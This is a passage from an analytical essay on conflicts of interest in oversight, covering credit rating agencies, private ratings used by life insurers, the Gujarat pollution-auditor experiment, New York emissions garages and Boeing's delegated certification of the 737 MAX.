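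Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to make expensive downgrades after S&P's settlement. Their data end in December 2016, so they cover less than two years after that settlement and none of the period after Moody's settlement. The missing Moody's period matters less because S&P rated about 95% of the loans. A modest improvement after S&P's settlement could still have gone undetected in such a short time. But the agencies' behavior had not changed noticeably after the 2008 crisis either, when they already had reason to fear lawsuits.

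The settlements may have done little to deter this kind of leniency. Prosecutors could show that an agency had departed from its published method for rating mortgage securities, but they would find it much harder to prove that a downgrade should have come five months earlier, since analysts can honestly disagree about timing.

### Bad ratings without new fees

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examines a period when there were almost no fees to earn from rating bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). If fees were the whole problem, ratings should have improved in that period. Banks issued $509 billion of these bonds in 2006 and almost none after 2007. S&P could then earn next to nothing by pleasing the issuers of such bonds, and it had a damaged reputation to repair.

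S&P's ratings stayed too high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade and had given only 36 the CC rating that Lucas considers appropriate for a bond certain to default. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. Some of the UBS forecasts he compares the ratings with were his own, but market prices at the time also implied heavy losses.

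This is good evidence that incompetence played a part, though S&P may have had other reasons to delay. Large downgrades would have meant admitting earlier mistakes, and the issuers might still have had other kinds of debt for S&P to rate. Herpfer and Maturana note that, according to the facts set out in the settlements, both agencies had avoided downgrading failing securities because doing so could hurt their business.

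Lucas also thinks issuer-pays does harm. He argues that it let S&P make money for decades without being good at judging credit, so its skills declined. If he is right, the conflict of interest did damage by leading S&P to invest little in detection, and ending issuer fees would not quickly restore those skills. He would require agencies to earn part of their income by selling credit research to investors, who have more reason to care whether it is right.

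### The case for issuer-pays

Mandel (2020) defends the current system in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank. When borrowers pay, agencies can publish their ratings for free, so anyone can check them. Investors who pay have interests of their own. Before they buy a bond, they would like a low rating that makes it cheaper. Once they own it, they would rather the agency did not downgrade it and make their portfolio look bad.

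This is a strong reason not to assume that investor-paid ratings are unbiased, but they may still be better than borrower-paid ones. Baghai and Becker cite a 2013 study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia that found investor-paid ratings more precise.

Mandel also points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over the next ten years. So the ratings did contain useful information. But the securities would have been in the same order if the agencies had rated every one three notches too high. A bank or pension fund needs the level of the ratings to be right, as well as the order, to know how much it could lose.

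His other defense is that investors notice unreliable ratings and demand more interest. He cites a 2019 study that found they did so for bonds with inflated ratings. He also says that most buyers want ratings from more than one agency. That should limit ratings shopping, but it did not protect buyers of CDOs with two AAA ratings. Evidence from the secondhand loan market also suggests that some investors do not demand enough interest.

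### The proposed rating board

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that rates each new structured security. The Senate passed the proposal, but the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, told the SEC to study it first. The SEC then had to put the system in place unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better, as Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains.

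In December 2012, the SEC sent Congress a report that, according to the law firm Orrick, compared the board with changing an existing SEC program for structured securities and with paying agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The report chose none of the three options and recommended a roundtable as the next step. One worry was that issuers could still shop around by buying extra ratings to publish beside the assigned one. SEC advisory committees were still discussing other ways to pay the agencies in 2019 and early 2020, and the board did not exist ten years after Congress passed the law.

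Mandel objects that random assignment would give agencies little reason to do good work, since they would get the same number of jobs either way. Somebody would also have to decide which agencies belonged on the list, and if the government decided, it might punish an agency for downgrading government debt.

A board could give more work to agencies with better records, but it would take years to establish those records. In Gujarat, a second team could check a pollution auditor's reading within weeks, whereas the board would have to wait for bonds to default. Suppose an agency rates 500 bonds that should each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of defaulting in a year. If its ratings are accurate, about five bonds will default in ten years. If it is so lenient that the real risk is twice as high, about ten will, but bad luck or a recession could produce the same difference.

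US regulators have made more progress in reducing their own reliance on ratings. According to Lucas, bank regulations no longer use them, which removes one source of guaranteed demand. Insurance regulators stopped using them for mortgage-backed securities but still rely on them for other investments.

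## Private credit ratings used by life insurers

Borrowers pay for their own credit ratings, which creates a conflict of interest. Making investors pay instead, as they did until the 1970s, should fix this as long as investors want accurate ratings. But US life insurers, among the largest buyers of corporate bonds, have a reason to want high ratings, because regulators let them hold less capital against a bond with a better rating.

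Many of the ratings life insurers rely on are now private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors. US life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, about 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that most of the ratings come from three firms, Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA).

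### Why an insurer might want a high rating

A life insurer collects money today and may not pay the claim for decades. To make sure it can pay, state regulators require it to hold capital against possible losses, with more for riskier investments. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, uses credit ratings to set the amount, on a scale it changed in 2021. The table shows the basic requirement for a $100 million bond, using figures from The Royal Gazette, *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) and *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026).

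| Rating | Capital required before the change | Capital required now |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A- | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | About $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Suppose a bond should be rated BB+, but an agency rates it BBB, two notches higher. The insurer now needs about $1.65 million less capital, which it can pay out to its owners or use to grow. It still collects the interest of a BB+ bond if the market prices the bond correctly.

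A life insurer loses money if a bond it holds defaults, so it has good reason to find out how risky the bond is. But it can do that analysis itself and use the rating only to satisfy the regulator. If its losses threaten its solvency, its policyholders are at risk too.

The old scale had six broad categories, which encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each. The new scale has 20, which mostly removes that incentive, but almost every notch in a bond's rating now affects how much capital an insurer needs.

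### Who pays

Published accounts disagree about who pays for private ratings and who sees them. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, say the investor pays and is the only one who sees the rating. Other accounts say the borrower sees it too. KBRA's standard disclosure, printed at the end of a research note by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), lists issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters of debt as the parties that pay for its ratings. "Insurers" there probably means companies that guarantee bonds, not life insurers that buy them. The disclosure covers all of KBRA's ratings, public and private.

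Investors probably pay for some private ratings and issuers for others, but there seems to be no published count of each. Insurers' regulatory filings don't identify the agency behind a private rating or who paid it, so private ratings as a group are a poor test of how investor payment affects ratings. Who pays may also matter little at insurers affiliated with fund managers such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, since one financial group can both arrange a loan and run the insurer that buys it.

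Egan-Jones provides a better test because investors paid for its ratings, which Fazeli studied in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*. The agency rated higher-yielding bonds more favorably, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. Fazeli then looked at bonds also rated by Moody's, which borrowers pay. Egan-Jones was again more generous to the higher-yielding ones, and more so where a better rating could move a bond into a category with a lower capital requirement.

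A bond can have a high yield because it is hard to sell, so Egan-Jones's generous ratings of high-yielding bonds don't prove that it understated the risk of default. But difficulty in selling would not explain why its ratings were more generous where that saved insurers capital.

Earlier studies found investor-paid ratings stricter or more precise than borrower-paid ones. Drexler and Polacek attribute the difference to investors' motives. Investors in the earlier studies wanted information to help them choose bonds, while a life insurer may want a lower capital requirement. Banks can have the same motive, since higher ratings on their loans can reduce the capital they need. *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings* (Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki, 2019) found that loan ratings were too high for borrowers about whom outsiders knew little.

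### The comparison of 109 securities

The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office rates some of the securities that insurers own. In 2024 another NAIC team looked at 109 securities that the office had rated and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap averaged 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, which implies that small agencies rated about three quarters of the sample. The private ratings moved 17 securities from speculative to investment grade. The team warned that using such ratings unadjusted could leave insurers with too little capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

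The sample probably exaggerates how generous private ratings are in general. An insurer that is happy with the office's rating has little reason to look for another, so the 109 securities may include an unusually large share of disputed cases. They are better evidence that insurers that wanted a higher rating could find one by shopping around. The office's analysts might also have been too strict, and the comparison did not follow the securities to see which ratings were right.

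After the industry protested, the NAIC withdrew the report and has not released a new version. It said that the report needed "further editorial work" and that it was evaluating how people could misconstrue or misuse the information it published. Neither explanation identifies an error in the figures.

The withdrawal led to a dispute between the agencies. When Fitch used the report to argue that private ratings were lenient, KBRA accused it of a lack of due diligence at best, and at worst of inventing a story to win business. Fitch replied that it had also relied on studies from 2022 with similar results. The two firms compete for this work, so each has a commercial interest in the outcome.

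### The Columbia study

A much larger study, *Rating Without Market Discipline*, followed in May 2026. In this Columbia Business School working paper, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi examined insurers' annual filings on more than $4 trillion of assets. They compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade and counted how often insurers wrote down a bond because they no longer expected its value to recover.

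Insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond as a publicly rated one, although the rate was below 1% for both. Agencies were also less likely to downgrade privately rated bonds. A public rating had to be two to three notches lower than a private one to go with the same rate of write-downs, so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. The study estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

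They also found that when bonds moved from the NAIC's own analysts to a private agency, their ratings rose more than four times as often as they fell, Institutional Investor reports. That fits the comparison of 109 securities, but the same selection problem applies.

### KBRA's objections

In June, Cox and colleagues published KBRA's reply, which makes seven criticisms of the method. The first is that a write-down is an accounting decision. A borrower can default without the insurer recording a write-down in that period, and an agency can downgrade a bond that the insurer never writes down. KBRA would rather judge ratings by defaults and rating changes over time. The objection is fair, but the error could go in either direction. Brokers or the insurers themselves value many privately rated assets, so insurers may find it easier to postpone write-downs on these assets than on bonds with visible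 market prices.

Second, losses are rare, and the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of several million. Private loans are more often secured by the borrower's assets, so lenders may recover more after a default. If they do, twice as many write-downs would not necessarily mean twice the losses.

KBRA's third point is that the researchers inferred the two-notch gap from write-downs rather than observing it directly. They assumed that the relationship between write-downs and ratings among public bonds is stable and also holds for private ones. KBRA's fourth point is that they applied a two-notch downgrade to every privately rated bond when estimating the missing capital, although the strongest results came from speculative-grade bonds, which KBRA puts at about 10% of the total.

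The study used employment data that Revelio Labs collects from websites to suggest that analysts at the agencies most active in private ratings had less experience. KBRA questions whether the data cover the right people and points out that nobody has linked experience to better ratings. It adds that the old agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the 2008 crisis, which is hard to dispute. The study also couldn't match ratings to the agencies that issued them, so a careful agency gets the same blame as a lenient one. KBRA and Morningstar both object to this, and both say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings.

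The seventh objection is to the study's explanation that private ratings are less reliable because the market can't see them and punish mistakes. KBRA says this explanation relies heavily on a very small number of bonds that have both a public and a private rating.

KBRA also argues that the problem would be small even if the study were right. It estimates the missing capital at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's capital. The industry's capital ratio would fall from 868% to 830% of a regulatory benchmark. KBRA's argument is persuasive for the average insurer. Some insurers hold twice the average share of privately rated assets, but even if the effect on them were twice as large, an insurer with an average ratio would see it fall by only about 76 percentage points. The danger would be greater for an insurer that started with little capital to spare, or if more bad loans came to light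 in a recession than in the fairly calm years the study covers.

### Default risk or difficulty in selling

Private loans often pay more interest than public bonds with the same rating. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) argues that most of the extra interest compensates investors for holding loans that are hard to sell. Insurers can accept this because they usually keep their investments until maturity. If this is right, a high yield is weak evidence that a loan's rating is inflated.

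Drexler and Polacek tried to separate the two risks in a paper published in September 2026. They started with about 57,000 bonds that life insurers had bought since 2020. After allowing for features such as maturity and seniority, privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. That is roughly the difference between public ratings of A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart.

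They then counted defaults. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones, a difference equivalent to about one rating notch, which explains perhaps 0.57 points of the extra interest. To measure how hard the bonds were to sell, they looked at how much the price fell when insurers sold one before maturity. If insurers sold all of an issue, the extra discount on a privately rated one would be worth about 0.47 points of interest. Together, these rough estimates leave about 0.2 points unexplained, so attributing all of the extra interest to rating inflation would greatly overstate the inflation. But private ratings may make bonds harder to sell, because other buyers can't see the ratings or don't trust them.

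The average also combines very different results for different types of security. The extra interest was 2.22 points for publicly issued bonds with a private rating, 0.59 points for privately placed corporate bonds, which are a much larger group, and indistinguishable from zero for privately placed asset-backed securities. Three notches is therefore a poor description of a typical private loan.

The default data are more worrying for the bonds that were supposed to be safe. In the better-rated half of the sample, privately rated bonds were 1.3 percentage points more likely to default, a difference equivalent to three rating notches. There was no difference in the riskier half. This weakens KBRA's claim that there is no evidence of a problem outside speculative grade, and the evidence is based on defaults, as KBRA wanted. But it conflicts with the Columbia results, which were strongest for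 speculative-grade bonds. Only 64 of the privately rated bonds defaulted, so it is too early to be confident about where ratings are most inflated.

Bonds with private ratings were no more likely to default than other bonds with the same yield. Buyers had apparently recognized the extra risk and demanded more interest for it. The ratings distorted capital requirements more than they distorted investors' judgment of the risk.

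### Secrecy or capital

Insurers that use private ratings say they want to keep sensitive business information confidential. The 2021 change in capital requirements offers a way to test this explanation, because only some insurers happened to own bonds that needed more capital under the new scale. If confidentiality were the only motive, those insurers and the others should have increased their use of private ratings by similar amounts.

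Gschossmann and colleagues found that insurers that lost more from the change increased their use of private ratings more. An insurer whose exposure was one standard deviation greater raised the privately rated share of its bonds by 0.77 percentage points, from an average of 1.57% before the change. The shift was strongest at insurers short of capital. Among bonds that the same company issued at the same time, the privately rated ones had capital requirements about 1.9 percentage points lower. Private bonds are more often secured, which could justify a better rating. But security should also lower their interest rate, and they paid about 0.95 percentage points more than public bonds with the same rating.

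The rule change appeared to make the most affected insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

Drexler and Polacek, like Gschossmann and colleagues, found that the insurers most affected by the change made greater use of private ratings, but the two studies differ on the timing. In Drexler and Polacek's data, the effect appeared among large insurers in 2018, after the NAIC had announced the new scale, peaked in 2021 and was gone by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found that it began around the time of the change and kept growing. If Drexler and Polacek are right, closer supervision may already have made private ratings less useful for saving capital.

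### Challenging a rating

As part of that supervision, insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating since 2022, and since 2024 a bond without one has received a capital charge of 23.8%. Some of the reports were nearly useless. One was a single paragraph with no numbers, which said the agency had considered economic scenarios for "rated sovereign economies". The regulators then required reports to contain actual analysis, although they said most already did, according to NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force* (2025).

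The stronger measure lets the NAIC challenge the rating itself. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the NAIC was considering using its own analysis where agencies' ratings of a security differed by at least three notches. An NAIC committee adopted a version of the idea on August 29, 2024, effective January 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities*. The NAIC's staff can now question a rating they consider unreasonable, and state regulators decide whether insurers may keep using it. *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* (Rosanes) describes the power as covering ratings more than three notches from the NAIC's own view.

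Much of the inflation that researchers have measured would fall below that threshold. The average gap among the 109 securities was 2.74 notches, and the Columbia estimate was two to three. An agency could raise every rating by two notches without risking a challenge.

The legal authority for this power took effect on January 1, 2026, but the NAIC couldn't use it yet. Rosanes says the regulators gained the power that January, while KBRA's *Private Credit* says its implementation was delayed. Three weeks before the authority took effect, NAIC staff had said that the necessary computer systems and data-security agreements were unfinished, according to NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force Dec. 10, 2025, Minutes* (2025). The power was operational by the association's August meeting (NAIC, 2026). Hackers had broken into the NAIC's systems in June. Some systems were still offline in late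 August, and the NAIC extended its deadlines for filing private ratings, according to Recamara (2026), in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*.

The regulators plan to review the agencies as well as individual ratings, and might bar agencies with persistent problems. In 2025 they hired the consultancy PwC to design the review and asked all eight agencies whose ratings they accept for their rating histories. By December, a month after the deadline, only one had sent a complete set. The NAIC published a proposal in May 2026 and sent it back for revision in August after receiving comments, according to NAIC's *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026). It hopes to adopt the review in 2027. Existing agencies would then keep provisional approval for 36 months, according to NAIC documents, so one with a poor record could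 keep supplying ratings until at least 2030.

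## The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Research on credit ratings mostly depends on changes that agencies and regulators made for their own reasons, such as S&P's decision to start charging borrowers. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues themselves changed the overseers' incentives, in a trial they ran in 2009 and 2010 with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

### The old system

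In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to have outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

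On paper the rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could revoke its license for filing a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But the plants chose the auditors and paid them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants reported paying about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly $800. An auditor who had agreed on the results beforehand did not need to take the readings. The board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board was not following up on them, but the court refused.

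### What the researchers changed

The plants in the trial were around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about $480 on average | $900 in the first year; $700 to $1,050 in the second, depending on accuracy |
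| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced backchecks, with a 20% probability |

Engineering colleges did the backchecks, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants, so they had no business to win from them. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

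Toward the end of that year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the board. The researchers used these checks to measure how often audits had been wrong when plants chose and paid the auditor.

### False passes

The pattern is clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit and 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, as would be expected if auditors made up much the same safe-looking number for clean and dirty plants.

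For all pollutants together, 84.5% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 55.7% of the backcheck readings. The difference implies that the auditors falsely passed about 29% of all readings. That rate understates how poor the audits were, because only 44% of readings were violations, and the auditors passed about two thirds of those.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have turned on their filters for the day, whereas the backchecks were a surprise. This may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks. But a temporary cleanup does not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, yet most of the gap disappeared for them.

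The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting apparently continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while only 14% of backcheck readings fell there.

Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the dirtiest plants failed to file more often in one group than in the other. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for known differences between plants that did and didn't file, the estimated drop in false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

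### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have worked simply by attracting honest firms. To test this, Duflo and colleagues looked at auditors who worked under both systems at once. More firms had applied for the new work than the researchers needed, so each got a limited number of plants and could also take ordinary clients. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems.

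The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one, compared with a difference of 15 points across all auditors. If honest firms had produced the improvement, it should have shrunk or vanished when each firm was compared with itself. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the higher fees helped just by giving firms more money to do good work, because a richer firm could have spent that money at all its plants.

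Plants under the old system chose their auditors, so a firm's own clients may have been cleaner than the plants it was randomly assigned, which could explain part of the difference in its readings. Comparing each reading with its backcheck removes this problem, but far fewer readings had backchecks. By that measure, the new system eliminated about half of the underreporting when the researchers compared the same firms under both systems, and nearly 70% when they compared all auditors. If the new system had no effect on a given firm, a same-firm difference that large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence that incentives changed the auditors' behavior is strong, but the most careful comparison is less certain than the headline result.

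### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system had cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

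The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cut back were the worst polluters and many remained over the limit. The board's penalties gave these plants the most reason to cut back. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a slightly dirty plant but could lead to the closure of a very dirty one.

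The estimate also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

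More checking alone did not reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to 3ie, describes a second experiment that sent recently retired board staff to inspect plants. This roughly doubled inspections, from two a year to four. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

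### Which change mattered

The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. A higher fee gives an auditor no reason to be honest if nobody checks the work, and backchecks are a weak threat if plants still choose their auditors and reward the lenient ones. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the readings.

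Skipping the sampling and laboratory work would have saved an auditor about $400 per audit, and no penalty could deter this without any checks to expose it. If one audit in five gets a backcheck that always exposes cheating, getting caught must cost the auditor more than $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Losing its license would cost far more, since one team could audit up to 15 plants a year for total fees of $13,500.

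Two findings that do not rely on random assignment support this reasoning. Auditors under the new system began reporting much higher pollution at the start of the second year, just as their pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old system, an auditor's reports became more accurate when it had recently been backchecked at another plant under that system.

Backchecks suit pollution better than many other things that overseers judge, because a second team can measure it again. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year might suit that work better. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the people doing the backchecks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

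### Car inspections in New York

New York State sets the fee for vehicle emissions tests and audits the private garages that do them, but it lets customers choose the garage. The fee is about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and revoked 66 licenses.

The test fee is a small part of what a customer is worth to a garage. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost its owner more than $2,200 a year. Failing the car might bring in some repair work, but the owner can take it to another garage for a second test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

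*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A garage's pass rate rose by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional garage within 0.2 miles, after allowing for the neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional garage turned about one failure in 80 into a pass.

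Nobody assigned garages to locations at random, and crowded areas may differ in other ways. But garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electric utility, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. New garages, which needed customers and could not attract them with a lower price, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

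The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until somebody has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one for newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and made almost no difference for the newer ones. Better driving or maintenance in crowded areas would not produce such a sharp break between two model years.

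These effects are small, but they measure only the leniency that each additional rival adds, and a garage with no rival nearby may cheat too. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, based on an older type of test, that estimated garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. A fixed price evidently does not stop garages from being lenient when customers can go elsewhere, which strengthens the case for random assignment.

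### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012. A court had created the audits, so a court also had to approve changes to them, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulators can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

The reform was supposed to include backchecks, and 3ie announced in 2015 that auditors' work would be double-checked. 3ie found that four years later, the board's officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending outside experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable" and left the rest for later. No official explained why. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors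 may have used their influence.

This is a serious omission. Randomly assigned auditors no longer have to please a plant to be hired again, but without backchecks they can still invent readings and keep the fee, or take a bribe. No published study seems to have tested whether audits became more accurate after 2015, so we can't assume that the 80% fall in false passes carried over to the system Gujarat adopted.

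Three of the researchers who ran the trial later helped set up an emissions trading market in Surat, where factories already had devices that sent the regulator live readings of their particulate emissions. J-PAL reports that factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the ordinary rules. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from the market rather than from better measurement.

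Other states were slower to act on the audit trial. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model but, as of 2019, still let firms certify their own compliance once a year. The national government issued audit rules in August 2025, but at the end of December the environment ministry was still choosing an agency to run the system. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the environment minister was promoting the audits as a way to enforce environmental standards.

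The national rules assign auditors at random, as Gujarat does. They also let a government officer's report override a conflicting audit if the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, objects that this makes the audits purely advisory. This power to override auditors could serve as a kind of backcheck if officers measure the pollution again, but it could also let an official clear a plant that an honest auditor had failed. The rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which is happening.

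## Boeing staff who certify Boeing aircraft

In Gujarat, the researchers made auditors more honest partly by no longer letting the plants choose and pay them. That remedy is hard to apply when the overseer works for the company it checks. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve Boeing's work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing managers influence their salaries and careers.

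Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what Boeing's certification staff and the FAA knew about the software involved in both crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and meeting notes.

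### What the employees may sign

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate for each plane it builds. To get the type certificate, it must show that the design meets the rules, and someone acting for the FAA must agree. The FAA can delegate much of this checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" approve designs, witness tests and inspect factory work, and they can issue airworthiness certificates when the FAA allows it. They must act independently of Boeing while doing this work. The FAA remains responsible for the result and issues the type certificate itself.

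Regulators around the world delegate in this way partly because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best, which is also an argument for letting AI companies test their own models. Regulators also have too few staff to do all the work themselves. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees for about 1,500 representatives, with roughly one FAA engineer for every 60 representatives.

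The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. Several investigations concluded that the FAA should have kept some of those tasks. It also depended heavily on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design were new.

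### The flight-control software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it before both crashes. On the first flight, it activated more than 20 times as the pilots struggled to keep control.

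Boeing's representatives had known about some of the dangers for years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure:

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew of the result; the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
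| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact" | A representative agreed to the plan; the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA |
| 2015–2016 | Representatives questioned the reliance on one sensor and the pilots' ability to handle repeated activations | The representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not tell the FAA |
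| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered planes knowing that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of them | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a condition within four seconds, so the 2012 result should have worried anyone who saw it. But representatives had no general duty to pass such information on, so not every nondisclosure in the table broke a rule. Some representatives recognized the danger and raised it with colleagues. They therefore failed in a different way from Gujarat's auditors, who reported false readings. The FAA underestimated the probability of a violation because the evidence stayed inside Boeing.

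Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers raise many concerns while developing an aircraft, and the committee selected these from about 600,000 pages of records after two crashes showed which ones mattered. Still, the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better compliance would not have been enough.

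### Cost and schedule

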